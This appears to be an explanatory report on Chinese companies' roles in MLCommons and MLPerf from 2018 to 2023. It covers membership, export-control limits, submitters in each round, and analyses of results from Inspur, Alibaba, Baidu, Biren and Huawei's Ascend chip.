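# Chinese companies in MLCommons and other open AI benchmarking consortia

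## How MLCommons works and what taking part in it means

MLCommons is a US-based non-profit consortium through which technology companies and researchers write tests for artificial intelligence (AI) and publish the results. Its best-known product is MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast a computer system trains or runs an AI model. In late 2023 the consortium also began work on chatbot safety, which led to AILuminate, a benchmark that grades a chatbot by how often it answers hazardous prompts unsafely. MLCommons counts more than 125 members and affiliates, ten benchmark suites and over 72,000 MLPerf results.

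People from the Chinese search company Baidu took part in the first meetings on the speed benchmarks in February 2018, along with people from Google and three American universities, according to MLCommons. No comparable involvement has turned up in the safety work, and AILuminate is not known to list any Chinese company among its named authors. The significance of this contrast depends on what counts as taking part, since a company can pay for membership and do nothing, and its product can be central to a benchmark without anyone at the company having worked on it.

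### What the consortium is for

A chip maker that tests its own chip can nearly always find a task on which the chip looks good, and its rivals can do the same with other tasks, so buyers cannot compare the results. A benchmark consortium gets the rivals to agree beforehand on the task, the rules and the measurement method, and then has them check one another's results.

Computer companies set up SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, in 1988 to compare processors, and the founders of MLPerf took it as a model. In its early press releases, MLPerf (2019) credited SPEC with helping processors get 1.6 times faster every year for 15 years. This probably overstates SPEC's role, since chip manufacturing was improving quickly anyway, but it shows what MLPerf's founders hoped for.

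Companies join for different reasons. At the launch, Haifeng Wang, who ran Baidu's AI group, spoke as a buyer of hardware, saying that a benchmark like MLPerf let the company compare platforms and make better decisions about data centres. When the consortium was being formed, MLCommons used slides to offer large software companies cheaper computing and a chance to make sure that the benchmarks matched their own use of AI. A company that wants its kind of work included in the benchmarks therefore has a reason to join while the rules are still being decided. Chip and server makers could expect a bigger market.

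### One round of MLPerf, step by step

MLCommons publishes MLPerf results in dated rounds. Its rules in force around 2024 set a goal of two rounds a year for training and two for inference (running a finished model on new inputs). Each round starts about seven months before the first submissions.

The working group, a standing committee for that benchmark, first decides how many tests it can handle. About 26 weeks before the deadline, it picks the areas to add or drop, such as image recognition or translation. It can add at most two benchmarks and usually aims for one or none. A task force then drafts a proposal for the workload, the AI model that every submitter must train or run. The draft goes to an advisory board, which exists largely to bring in opinions from people who will not be submitting. The board can approve the draft, reject it or ask for changes. The working group must then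 accept the workload, by consensus if possible and by vote if not.

The reference code comes next. It is a plain working version of the task that specifies the problem, the model and the quality a system must reach. On the standard timetable, the working group freezes the model 20 weeks before the deadline and completes the code at 16 weeks. After that, it accepts only bug fixes. The inference group freezes its model at 14 weeks and completes its code at 9. Submitters adapt this code to their own machines, which takes much of the engineering effort.

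A company that wants to submit registers at least eight weeks before the submission date, signs a licence covering the code it contributes and starts attending meetings. On that day, a Friday, it hands in a description of its system, its code, the scripts that ran the test and the logs of the results. Half an hour after the deadline, every submitter receives a summary of all the scores.

Competitors then review each other's entries. The review committee consists of the working group's chairs, the consortium's executive director, the president of its board and a representative of each submitter. The committee files objections in the first week and settles them in the second, and submitters correct or withdraw their entries in the third. The committee seeks what the rules call "grudging consensus". If it can't reach one, the submitters vote, with one vote per organisation, and people who have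 not submitted vote only to break a tie. If the tie still can't be broken, a random number generator decides. Submitters may vote on objections to their own entries. MLCommons does not try to remove this conflict of interest and relies on the competing interests to balance out. Two thirds of the submitters can reject an entry they judge deceptive.

The committee's discussions, votes and decisions are confidential to its members and that round's submitters. The results become public on the Wednesday of the fourth week after submission.

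Companies outside the official process can still run the tests. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to label any score they publish "unverified" and to wait until two weeks after the official results are released before publishing it. So a firm that no longer appears in the official lists may still be running the tests in-house or publishing scores that no competitor has checked.

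### What the two numbers measure

The training score is the time a system takes to train a model to a set quality. In the July 2019 round, for example, the image-recognition model had to reach 75.9% accuracy, and timing began when the system first accessed the training data.

The benchmark measures time to a target because a system that processes more images per second can still take longer to get there, even though images per second would be much simpler to count. In an invented example, two systems train on a set of 1.2 million images. System A processes 40,000 images a second, so each pass through the set takes 30 seconds, and it reaches the target after 40 passes, or 20 minutes. System B processes 60,000 a second and finishes a pass in 20 seconds, but it gets that speed by handling the images in bigger batches, and the model learns less from each pass. It needs 66 passes, or 22 minutes.

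Inference is tested in several scenarios. In the Offline scenario, the system has all the inputs at once, and its score is the number it handles per second. The Server scenario imitates a website, with queries arriving at irregular moments, and the score is the highest rate the system can sustain while still answering nearly all of them within a time limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99% of answers must arrive within 100 milliseconds. A machine answers 99.8% of queries in time at 1,000 queries a second and 99.1% at 1,200, but at 1,300 a queue builds up and the share drops to 96%. Its score is about 1,200. The same machine might reach 1,600 in the Offline scenario, which has no time limit. A system can also gain speed by using less precise arithmetic, so the rules set a minimum accuracy, which for many tests is 99% or 99.9% of the target.

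### Two divisions, and other people's chips

MLPerf sorts results into a closed division and an open division. In the closed division, all submitters must use the same model and, for training, the same optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model as it learns), so that differences in score come from the hardware and the software that drives it. In the open division, submitters may change the model or use a different one. This suits a company with a clever software technique, but it makes the results much harder to compare with those of other submitters.

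Both divisions measure whole systems. An entry records the processors, accelerators (the specialised chips that do most of the AI work), memory, network and cooling. This explains why many submitters enter machines built around another company's chip, very often Nvidia's. Server makers sell complete machines, and two servers with the same accelerators can differ in how fast the chips exchange data, how hot they run and how well the maker has tuned the software. Customers can take a good place in the table as evidence that a maker builds and tunes its machines well.

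A Chinese company's name among the submitters is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about Chinese chips. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, could top a category with American accelerators, and the result would reflect both Inspur's engineering and Nvidia's chips.

### Legal form, money and votes

MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. These organisations pay no tax on their ordinary income, but unlike charities they exist to serve the common interests of an industry. MLCommons's address is in Dover, Delaware.

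An association of competitors that meets behind closed doors risks antitrust lawsuits. In September 2020 MLCommons therefore registered under an American statute that limits antitrust plaintiffs to recovering actual damages from a joint research venture. To get this protection, it had to disclose its members. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) named the first members, and the department has since published further notices as companies joined and left. These notices are the best public record of MLCommons' membership. The January 2026 notice, for instance, records that Alibaba and the Beijing server maker Nettrix had withdrawn.

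Companies with ten or more employees pay to be members of MLCommons. In 2024 its *Join Our Community* page listed an annual fee of $75,000 for organisations with 500 or more full-time employees and $15,000 for those with 10 to 499, plus a joining fee of the same amount. Its 2025 *Get Involved* page lists $90,000 and $18,000, so a large firm would pay $180,000 in its first year. Membership is free for academics, individuals and organisations with fewer than ten staff.

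Whether a member can vote depends on its class of membership. Companies that pay as general members can vote, as can academics after six months as individual members. Government bodies and non-profits have no vote, even if they pay the full fee. Voting members elect the board of directors, and their representatives can stand for the board or chair a working group. None of these classes depends on nationality.

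### Who may join, and the export-control clause

MLCommons says on its *Our Members* page that it welcomes corporations, academics, non-profits, governments and individuals "on a non-discriminatory basis". It has also told the Justice Department that membership remains open, from its first notice in 2020 through the department's notice of March 2026.

There is one qualification, which mostly affects Chinese firms here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Entity List of organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods or technology without a licence. The grounds for listing have widened over the years and now include activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests (BIS, 2025). Listed organisations may join MLCommons, but what they may do as members has changed several times.

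| Approximate date | What MLCommons allowed listed members to do |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Nearly everything, except non-public benchmark review, the mobile inference and datasets groups, chairing a group and sitting on the board |
| Early 2024 | The same, with the datasets group no longer among the exceptions |
| Later in 2024 | Take part only as affiliates, who attend open groups silently and may not take part in benchmarks |
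| 2025 | Take part only in "Open Initiatives" |

The 2022 wording comes from an earlier version of MLCommons' *Get Involved* page, and the early 2024 wording from its *Join Our Community* page. Even under these milder versions, a member that had to stay out of non-public review could hardly submit to MLPerf in the ordinary way, because every submitter sits on a confidential review committee. The later 2024 wording left no doubt about this. MLCommons gives no reason for the clause on these pages, but the likely one is that American export law doesn't restrict published information, while sharing unpublished technical material with a listed company can require a licence.

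Huawei, the telecommunications and chip company, has been on the Entity List since 2019 but still joined MLCommons, as a Department of Justice notice of August 2021 records. The notice lists it as "Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. (ELO)" and doesn't explain the three letters, which may well refer to the Entity List. Huawei had left by the time of the department's December 2023 notice, but the March 2025 notice lists it as a member again, without the letters.

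Other benchmarking bodies have had the same problem. SPEC (2025) reports that BIS eased its regulations in late 2022, which let listed organisations again license SPEC's server energy efficiency test and join the committee that develops it. The exemption applied because the test supports an international standard, ISO/IEC 21836:2020. MLPerf supports no such standard, which may be part of why MLCommons kept its clause and then tightened it.

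### Five ways of being involved

It would be easy to run together several quite different facts under the heading of "Chinese participation".

Membership in MLCommons means only that a company has joined and, unless it is very small, pays a fee.

A company may also be a submitter, which takes much more work than membership alone. Its engineers have run the benchmark, handed over their code and defended the result in front of competitors. MLCommons accepts entries for review only from members and "test partners", outsiders who have signed a separate agreement. Nearly every submitter is therefore a member, but many members never submit.

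A company may contribute to a working group by helping to write the rules, tests or software. This role gives it the most influence over what a benchmark measures, but is also the hardest to trace, because attendance lists are rarely public and one has to rely on the names on papers and code. Entry requirements differ between groups. In 2025 MLCommons required people to be members or affiliates to join the groups that work on training and inference speed, but set no access requirement for the group behind AILuminate, its safety benchmark. Formally, a Chinese developer could therefore join the safety group more easily than the speed groups, so the admission rule would be a poor explanation for any absence of Chinese developers from the safety group.

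A company may also be the maker of a system under test, the product that a benchmark measures. In MLPerf the submitter chooses to enter the system, though the maker of the chip inside may have had no part in it. A tester can send prompts to a chatbot without asking its developer, so a published grade for a Chinese chatbot would not show that the developer had cooperated. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publicise results other than the official ones that MLCommons publishes, so a developer that tests its own chatbot with AILuminate cannot advertise the score. MLPerf is less strict and has a label for unverified scores.

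Finally, a company may have developed a model that MLPerf uses as a workload. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, an MLPerf working group can adopt it as the task that all submitters must run. Adoption reflects well on the model and is a sign that people use it, but it requires no decision by the developer beyond the original release.

A company can do any one of these without the others. One Chinese company might submit results on American chips for years without helping to write the rules, while another might supply the model that the whole industry runs without ever joining.

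### Which companies count as Chinese

"Chinese company" here means a company with its headquarters in mainland China, and a subsidiary is classified by its parent's headquarters. The addresses in official notices can be misleading. The first list of members gives a Sunnyvale, California, address for Baidu, listed as Baidu USA LLC, and a Cupertino address for Horizon Robotics, a Beijing maker of chips for cars, but both count as Chinese. Moffett AI also counts, though the evidence is thinner. The Department of Justice's August 2025 notice lists it as "Moffett AI Technology Shenzhen Co., Ltd." with an address in Los Altos, California.

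This report does not count Taiwanese firms as Chinese, so it excludes Foxconn Industrial Internet, which has a Shenzhen address but a Taiwanese parent. It mentions Lenovo separately where relevant, because the company runs its business from Beijing and North Carolina and is incorporated in Hong Kong. Including Lenovo would make the Chinese total somewhat higher.

The count covers only companies, so it also excludes universities, state institutes and individuals, such as the one in Beijing listed among the new members in the Department of Justice's notice of March 2026. A company that changes its name is still counted once. In December 2024 MLCommons reported that Inspur had left and IEIT Systems had joined, but IEIT Systems is the newer name of Inspur's server business.

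## Chinese firms at the founding of MLPerf and MLCommons, 2018 to 2020

Baidu was the only company besides Google at the February 2018 meetings that led to MLPerf. The other participants came from Harvard, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020), Google invited researchers who had published work on benchmarking machine learning and proposed that they create an industry standard. Everyone had doubts, because standards are hard to create and machine learning was a poorly understood process that involved a good deal of randomness and ran on very different kinds of software.

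Baidu's research arm was a suitable group to invite because it had released DeepBench, a set of speed tests for AI chips, in 2016. Harvard researchers had published the Fathom benchmark, and Stanford had DAWNBench, a competition to train models quickly and cheaply.

### What Baidu contributed

DeepBench times the low-level operations that different chips perform when they train or run a neural network (Hodak, Ellison and Dholakia, *Benchmarking AI Inference*, 2020). One test multiplies two large matrices, which takes about 7.3 billion separate multiplications. Engineers can use such tests to find out where a chip is slow, but buyers can't use them to find out how long a whole model will take to train. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, likewise found tests of this kind useful for development but too simple to capture full models.

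When MLPerf launched on 2 May 2018, it credited four earlier benchmarks as sources. It took the principle of covering software that companies use in production from DeepBench, the idea of a suite of programs from SPEC, and the split into two divisions from a sorting benchmark called SORT. The choice that shaped MLPerf most, to time a whole training run to a set accuracy, came from Stanford's DAWNBench.

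Greg Diamos was Baidu's most visible representative. On launch day, Patterson, Diamos and colleagues presented the new suite at an AI conference in New York (*MLPerf*, 2018), with two speakers from Google and one each from Baidu, Berkeley, Stanford and Harvard. A month later, *A Benchmark for Machine Learning from an Academic/Industry Cooperative* (Goyal, Narang and colleagues, 2018) listed 19 contributors. Diamos, Siddharth Goyal and Sharan Narang worked for Baidu, and five others worked for Google. The trade press credited the two companies equally, and the headline of *AI Gets New Benchmark* (Merritt, 2018) described Google and Baidu as the companies that "spearhead" the project. This probably overstates Baidu's role a little, since Google had called the first meeting and one of Google's engineers, Peter Mattson, became MLPerf's general chair.

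The first draft of the tests also used Baidu's work. The June slides by Goyal and colleagues set out seven tasks, each with a model and reference code. For sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a film review is favourable, the reference code used PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software framework for building neural networks. The speech recognition task used Deep Speech 2, a model developed by Baidu's researchers. Both tasks seem to have been dropped by that December, when MLPerf published its first results. The seven benchmarks listed then covered image classification, object detection, translation, recommendation and reinforcement learning, but not speech or sentiment.

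Baidu's early support mattered for MLPerf's standing because Facebook and Microsoft did not announce theirs until December 2018. Baidu also joined the Partnership on AI that year, a non-profit focused on the responsible use of AI.

### Who submitted results

Baidu helped start MLPerf but is not among the known submitters of any round from 2018 to 2020. Other Chinese companies began submitting in late 2019.

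| Results published | Benchmark | Submitters | From mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Training | 3 | None |
| July 2019 | Training | 5 | Unclear, since MLPerf did not name the five |
| November 2019 | Inference | 14 | Alibaba, Inspur, Tencent |
| July 2020 | Training | 9 | Alibaba, Inspur, Tencent and a Shenzhen institute |
| October 2020 | Inference | 23 | Inspur, possibly others |
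| October 2020 | Mobile devices | At least 4 | None known |
| November 2020 | Supercomputers | At least 6 | None known |

The three submitters in December 2018 were Google, Intel and Nvidia, which all designed AI hardware. The inference round of November 2019 attracted a much more varied group. According to the official announcement (MLCommons, 2019), the 14 submitters included three Chinese companies: the online retail and cloud company Alibaba, the server maker Inspur and the internet company Tencent. The announcement lists China among the five countries from which companies submitted results.

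Alibaba tested a chip it had designed itself, the HanGuang 800. Smith (2019), in *MLPerf Releases Official Results For First Machine Learning Inference Benchmark*, reported it as a preview entry, a category for systems that customers cannot buy yet but should be able to by about the next round. Alibaba also used its own software, HanGuang AI, which Reddi and colleagues include among the twelve frameworks in the round. This combination of a Chinese company, chip and software was unusual. Alibaba had already built its own benchmark for AI accelerators, AI Matrix, which tested basic operations as well as full models close to those the company used internally.

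The announcement does not describe individual systems, so it is less clear what Inspur and Tencent ran. Both probably used American chips, because Inspur builds servers around other companies' accelerators and Tencent mainly buys hardware.

It is doubtful whether Huawei took part in this round. HPCwire's *MLPerf Releases First Inference Benchmark Results; Nvidia Touts Its Showing* (2019) names Huawei among the submitters, but the official list does not. The article also gives 182 closed-division results on 44 systems, whereas MLPerf published 166 on 30. Reddi and colleagues report that the reviewers started with about 180 closed results, found about 40 problems and released 166, so HPCwire may have used a draft that MLPerf wrote before the review ended. In that case, Huawei could have entered and then withdrawn. However, Reddi and colleagues also count 14 organisations among the original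 entrants, the same number as in the final list, so a mistake by HPCwire seems more likely.

Chinese organisations made up a larger share of submitters in the July 2020 training round. MLCommons gives the number of submitters as nine without naming them. *Built for Speed*, a newsletter article from deeplearning.ai, lists eight: Nvidia, Google, Alibaba, Fujitsu, Intel, Inspur, Tencent and a "Shenzhen Institute". The ninth was evidently Dell, because ServeTheHome's *MLPerf 0.7 Training Results When Winners Only Apply* discusses a result from one of its servers. Four of the nine were therefore Chinese: the companies Alibaba, Inspur and Tencent, and the institute.

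Alibaba and Inspur both entered servers with Nvidia's new A100 accelerators, Alibaba's with Intel processors and Inspur's with AMD processors. Inspur's server had the fastest single-server time on ResNet-50, the image-recognition task, according to insideHPC's *Inspur NF5488A5 Breaks AI Server Performance Record in Latest MLPerf Benchmarks* (2020). All 52 results for on-premises systems, including Inspur's, came from Nvidia chips. Across the closed and open divisions together, 55 of 76 configurations used them.

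A further 23 organisations submitted to the inference round of October 2020, according to MLPerf (2020), which again gave only the number. ServeTheHome mentions Inspur and Lenovo among the server makers. No Chinese company is known to have submitted to the two smaller suites that produced their first results that autumn. One of these tested phones and laptops. Arm, Google, Intel, MediaTek, Qualcomm and Samsung led the group that developed it, and no Chinese phone maker was among the leaders.

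### Huawei's Ascend chip in the 2020 results

The July 2020 training results included the Ascend 910, a chip Huawei had designed as an alternative to Nvidia's. Six configurations used it, the largest with 512 chips. ServeTheHome noted that all six ran only ResNet-50, one of the suite's eight tasks. Four of the six were in the open division, which had only five entries.

Estimates of the Ascend chip's speed vary with the comparison. ServeTheHome compared the 512-chip Ascend system with a Google Cloud machine that used Nvidia's older V100. The Ascend system had about 64 times as many chips and was about 56 times as fast, which makes each Ascend chip about an eighth slower than a V100. But this understates what a single Ascend chip can do, because large clusters lose some speed when their chips exchange data. TechInsights found the 512-chip system 32% faster than a similar cluster, and cites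 Huawei's own figure of 1,787 images per second for a single chip, 9% better than the V100. These numbers suggest that the chip was roughly on a par with Nvidia's previous generation. They are little guide to its performance on other kinds of work, because Huawei tested only one task out of eight and presumably picked the one on which its software was most advanced.

ServeTheHome and TechInsights both treat the results as Huawei's own, but Huawei is not among the nine submitters whose names can be pieced together. The Shenzhen institute probably submitted them, though this is unconfirmed, since Alibaba and Inspur are known to have run Nvidia chips and Huawei has its headquarters in Shenzhen. *mlperf-v0.7*, a blog post from August 2020, is consistent with this. It lists the mainland Chinese submitters as Alibaba, Inspur and "Shenzhen*", and mentions Huawei only as the maker of MindSpore, a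 software framework that appeared in the results.

The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List 14 months earlier, in May 2019. This may be why the Ascend entries were under another organisation's name, though that is a guess. No US rule then barred Chinese companies in general from taking part in a benchmark, and Alibaba, Baidu, Inspur and Tencent were not on the list.

MLPerf was very open in these years. It had no legal form and relied on volunteers. In the November 2019 announcement, Christine Cheng of Intel, co-chair of the inference group, encouraged anyone developing an inference product to join the forum, working groups and meetings. The founders had intended from the start to hand the project to an independent organisation, and the June 2018 slides included an invitation to "every like-minded group" to take part before then.

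### The founding members of MLCommons

That organisation, MLCommons, began work on 3 December 2020. Clarke, in *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf*, gives a list of 42 founding organisations, nearly all of them companies, plus researchers from six universities. At least seven of the 42 were companies from mainland China:

- Alibaba
- Baidu
- Enflame, a Shanghai designer of AI accelerators
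- Horizon Robotics
- Inspur
- Nettrix
- Oppo, a phone maker that joined together with its chip subsidiary Zeku

One in six founding organisations was therefore Chinese. The seven Chinese companies had different reasons to care about the benchmarks. Baidu and Alibaba bought large amounts of hardware, Inspur and Nettrix sold servers, and Enflame, Horizon and Zeku designed chips. None of the six universities was Chinese.

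Tencent and Huawei are missing from the list. Huawei joined later. Tencent had submitted results to at least two rounds, which a company could do in the MLPerf years without belonging to any formal body.

Journalists treated the Chinese presence as ordinary. Clarke described the new consortium's smaller members as coming from across the globe and did not discuss their nationality. ServeTheHome complained at length that Nvidia had too few competitors in the July 2020 results, and its reviewer wrote that "seeing the Huawei Ascend 910 on here is great". The sharpest remark about Chinese companies, that they needed "more efforts to become remarkable", came from the August 2020 blog post. HPCwire, ServeTheHome and Clarke raised no security objection to Chinese participation, though critics may have raised one elsewhere.

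### Seats on the board and chairs of working groups

Alibaba held one of the six seats on MLCommons' founding board. The others went to representatives of Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and to Vijay Janapa Reddi, a Harvard professor. Baidu had no seat, although it had been involved since the first meeting.

Alibaba, a founding director, still had its seat in June 2021, when MLCommons first enlarged the board by adding directors from the chip companies Graphcore and Qualcomm and the software firm Myrtle.ai (MLCommons, 2021). MLCommons did not name Alibaba's representative in the announcement, and it is unclear when the company gave up the seat. Alibaba is very unlikely to have kept it beyond its membership, which had ended by January 2026.

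Chinese companies do not seem to have chaired any of the working groups in this period. The chairs named in MLPerf's announcements came from Google, Intel, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia, Harvard and small consultancies. One of the consultants was David Kanter, who later became the consortium's executive director. At SPEC, by contrast, Inspur has chaired the machine-learning committee. MLPerf's June 2019 list of 18 organisations that contributed to the inference benchmark also includes no Chinese companies. MLPerf presented these organisations as examples, so engineers from Alibaba or Tencent may well have helped without being mentioned. Even so, Chinese companies probably had more influence over MLCommons through Alibaba's vote on the board than through the groups that wrote the tests.

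## The years of heaviest Chinese participation, 2021 to 2023

Chinese companies were most active in MLPerf in the three years after MLCommons took it over. They made up 15% of the submitters to the September 2021 inference round and 29% a year later, when six of the 21 came from mainland China. By September 2023 their share had fallen back to 15%. Fewer of them entered the training rounds. Most of the Chinese submitters were server makers using Nvidia chips, but Alibaba tested a processor of its own design, and two chip start-ups, Biren and Moffett AI, published their first MLPerf scores.

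### Submitters in each round

| Inference results published | Version | Submitters | Companies from mainland China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | v1.0 | 17 | Alibaba, Inspur, possibly others | 12% or more |
| September 2021 | v1.1 | 20 | Alibaba, Inspur, Nettrix | 15% |
| April 2022 | v2.0 | 19 | Alibaba, H3C, Inspur, Nettrix | 21% |
| September 2022 | v2.1 | 21 | Alibaba, Biren, H3C, Inspur, Moffett AI, Nettrix | 29% |
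| April 2023 | v3.0 | 25 | Alibaba, H3C, Inspur, Moffett AI, Nettrix, xFusion | 24% |
| September 2023 | v3.1 | 26 | H3C, Inspur (as IEI), Moffett AI, xFusion | 15% |

The first row is a minimum because MLCommons announced only the number of submitters for April 2021, and the two Chinese names come from a partial list in IEEE Spectrum's *These Might Be the Fastest and Most Efficient AI Systems Around*. From September 2021, MLCommons named every submitter.

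MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Show Advances in Machine Learning Inference Performance and Efficiency* (2022) also lists Zhejiang Lab for the April 2022 round. Counting it would bring the Chinese total to five of 19, but it is a research institute founded by the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, so it falls outside a count of companies. Counting Lenovo, which entered all six rounds, would add one to every row.

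When MLCommons announced the September 2022 results, its executive director, David Kanter, welcomed Biren and Moffett AI. MLCommons' list the following April again had six Chinese companies, but the server maker xFusion had replaced Biren, which dropped out some months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. By September 2023, Alibaba and Nettrix were also gone from the list.

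The record for training has more gaps.

| Training results published | Version | Submitters | Companies from mainland China | Chinese institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | v1.0 | 13 | Inspur, Nettrix | Peng Cheng Laboratory with Peking University |
| December 2021 | v1.1 | 14 | Baidu, Inspur | None |
| June 2022 | v2.0 | 21 | Baidu, H3C, Inspur, Nettrix | Chinese Academy of Sciences (Institute of Automation) |
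| November 2022 | v2.1 | 18 | Unclear, since MLCommons did not name the 18 | Unclear |
| Mid-2023 | v3.0 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| November 2023 | v3.1 | 19 | xFusion | None known |

MLCommons listed the Peng Cheng entry in June 2021 as "PCL & PKU". According to AIwire's *Latest MLPerf Results See Intel, Graphcore, Google Increase Their Presence Behind Nvidia* (2021), it ran on 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. A Shenzhen institute had probably entered the same chip the year before, also under its own name rather than Huawei's. No other entry in these training rounds is known to have used a Chinese accelerator.

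Baidu first appears among the 14 submitters listed in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Training v1.1 AI Benchmarks* (2021), nearly four years after its researchers attended the founding meetings. It submitted again in June 2022, according to insideHPC's *MLPerf Results Highlight More Capable ML Training* (2022), but does not appear on later known lists.

A few more Chinese companies probably took part in the undocumented rounds. MLCommons' *Latest MLPerf Results Display Gains for All* gives only a total for November 2022. A year later, MLCommons (2023) congratulated four organisations on entering the training benchmark for the first time, and xFusion was not one of them. xFusion is also missing from the lists up to June 2022, so it must have first entered in one of the two undocumented rounds.

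### What Inspur's "titles" measured

Inspur, Nettrix and H3C built their servers around Nvidia's A100, the leading accelerator of the time. Most of their American and Taiwanese competitors did too, so the companies competed mainly on the engineering around the chip. *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel’s Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (Russell, 2022) reprinted submitters' statements about their machines. H3C reported 314,368 image queries a second, 11.5% more than in the previous round, and Nettrix credited liquid cooling with keeping its chips at their best working speed.

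Inspur advertised its results much more heavily. In December 2021 it announced that it had won 44 "titles" that year, by which it meant top scores in individual closed-division tasks (Inspur, 2021). It claimed 15 of the 30 tasks in the September inference round and seven of the eight single-server tasks in the December training round, so the other 22 titles must have come from the two earlier rounds.

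Some of these titles are a single measurement counted twice. Several inference models had separate tasks for the 99% and 99.9% accuracy levels, and a system that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one. In Inspur's (2021) table for September, one server wins the medical-imaging task at both levels with the same score, 498.03 samples per second. Three other scores appear twice in the same way, so the 15 titles come from 11 different scores.

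The training titles also cover only single servers. Kennedy reports in *Talking MLPerf Training V1.1 with Inspur and NVIDIA* that Inspur's best machine took 19.39 minutes to train the language model BERT in the December round. Companies with large clusters could finish far sooner. In June 2022, Google used 3,456 chips for its BERT entry, while Inspur used eight.

In September 2022 Inspur (2022) claimed first place in 19 of the 30 closed-division inference tasks, its best showing. Eight of the 19 came from one machine, the NF5468M6J, which could hold 24 A100s when a typical server had eight. It answered about 75,000 BERT questions a second, 94% more than Inspur's previous best. In April the same model had held up to 12 chips, according to an Inspur statement in *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?* (Russell, 2022). If Inspur filled the machine both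 times, doubling the number of chips almost doubled the speed.

The 75,000 is about 3,100 answers per chip. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had reached about 3,400 per chip in April with an eight-chip machine. The NF5468M6J's score is therefore useful to a buyer who wants the most work from one server, but much less useful to one who wants the most from each expensive chip. When Inspur limited the comparison to eight-chip servers that use Nvidia's fast NVLink connections, it led in seven of the 16 data-centre tasks, down from 12. It also faced no full-size server with Nvidia's newer H100 chip, because Nvidia had not entered one, as Gwennap notes in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores*.

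The titles are still decent evidence that Inspur could tune a server. Between April and September 2021, it raised its image-recognition score by 4.75% and its speech-recognition score by 3.83% without changing the hardware configuration. In training, it removed a bottleneck by moving image decoding from the CPU to the accelerators. It also says it trained ResNet-50, the image-recognition model, to the required accuracy in 15% fewer steps than usual.

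Nvidia helped Inspur tune its systems. Gavin Wang, a product manager at Inspur, said in ServeTheHome's *Inspur MLPerf Training v1.0 Insights* that tuning a system even to a publishable training result took an extreme amount of work, and that Nvidia spent a lot of time doing this with its partners. Nvidia also helped Azure, whose engineers thanked it for the instructions and software packages behind their entry.

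Nvidia also benefited, because it could advertise the A100 with scores that Chinese engineers had obtained. It said that ten partners, including Baidu and Inspur, had made more than 90% of all submissions to the December 2021 training round. All the Chinese entrants in the June 2022 round also used its platform. In the notes to its performance comparison for that round, Nvidia cited Inspur's servers for three of the eight tests and H3C's for two.

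### Alibaba's processor and Baidu's software

Alibaba sells cloud computing and can put its own hardware into its data centres. In both 2022 inference rounds it tested the Yitian 710, a general-purpose processor it designed, and reported running at about 35 times the original speed in April and about 55 times in September.

Those multiples mostly measure software. Alibaba ran a standard model on the Yitian, compressed it with its SinianML program and then ran the smaller version on the same processor. The compressed model also used 8-bit whole numbers, which the Yitian handles efficiently. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Inference v2.1 Results with Lots of New AI Hardware* points out that these results cannot be compared with closed-division ones because they were in the open division. They show that Alibaba was good at compressing models, but not whether the Yitian was faster than an Intel processor.

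Alibaba's closed-division entries are easier to compare but less informative about its own chips. In April 2022 it entered a small device called Haishen, which recognised an image in 0.75 milliseconds with an accelerator rated at 15 watts. The accelerator was probably American, since Krai, a British firm that prepares MLPerf entries, said it had helped Alibaba as a partner of the US chip maker Qualcomm, on systems that used Qualcomm's accelerators. In September Alibaba linked 32 A100s in four machines so that software could treat them as a single device, and reached 107,060 BERT queries a second over a network. Alibaba did not mention the HanGuang 800, the accelerator it had designed and entered in 2019, in its statements for either round.

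Baidu had an obvious product to promote, its own software framework PaddlePaddle. Nvidia listed the entrant as "Baidu PaddlePaddle". Other submitters ran the same Nvidia chips with other frameworks, so Baidu could show potential users that they would lose little speed by choosing PaddlePaddle.

### Biren's first public score

Biren, a start-up founded in 2019, had the most striking Chinese result of the period. In September 2022 it entered eight of its BR104 accelerator cards in the closed division of the data-centre suite. ServeTheHome identifies the host machine as an Inspur server.

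In the Offline scenario, Biren's eight cards processed about 424,600 images a second with ResNet-50 and about 22,100 text samples a second with BERT at the stricter 99.9% accuracy level, or roughly 53,000 images and 2,760 text samples per card. In the same round, Lenovo reported more than 300,000 images a second from a server with eight A100 cards, so Biren's machine was up to 40% faster on ResNet-50. Qualcomm reached 428,000 images a second with 18 accelerators.

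Gwennap, an analyst at TechInsights, concluded that the BR104 was the only chip apart from Nvidia's H100 to beat the A100, and that it did so on both models Biren entered. It trailed the H100, which Nvidia debuted in that round as a preview entry. Without the H100, Nvidia would have lost the lead on two benchmarks to a three-year-old company. ServeTheHome's reviewer found the result "quite amazing for a first GPU-architecture accelerator" and wondered how Biren had managed it so much more quickly than AMD and Intel.

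Gwennap was also impressed that the BR104 ran at 300 watts, less than either Nvidia chip, but that figure is the card's rated limit. MLPerf lets submitters measure the electricity a system uses, but Biren's statement includes no such measurement. The comparison is therefore between ratings and is weak evidence of energy used per answer.

Biren published scores for two of the suite's six models, ResNet-50 and BERT. The other four covered object detection, medical imaging, speech recognition and recommendation, which use a chip in different ways. A recommendation model spends much of its time looking up entries in very large tables, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. The medical-imaging model processes large three-dimensional scans. A speech model produces its output one step at a time, which makes it hard to use all of a large chip's capacity. A chip that beats the A100 on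 those two models could be well behind it on any of the other four, or be unable to run them.

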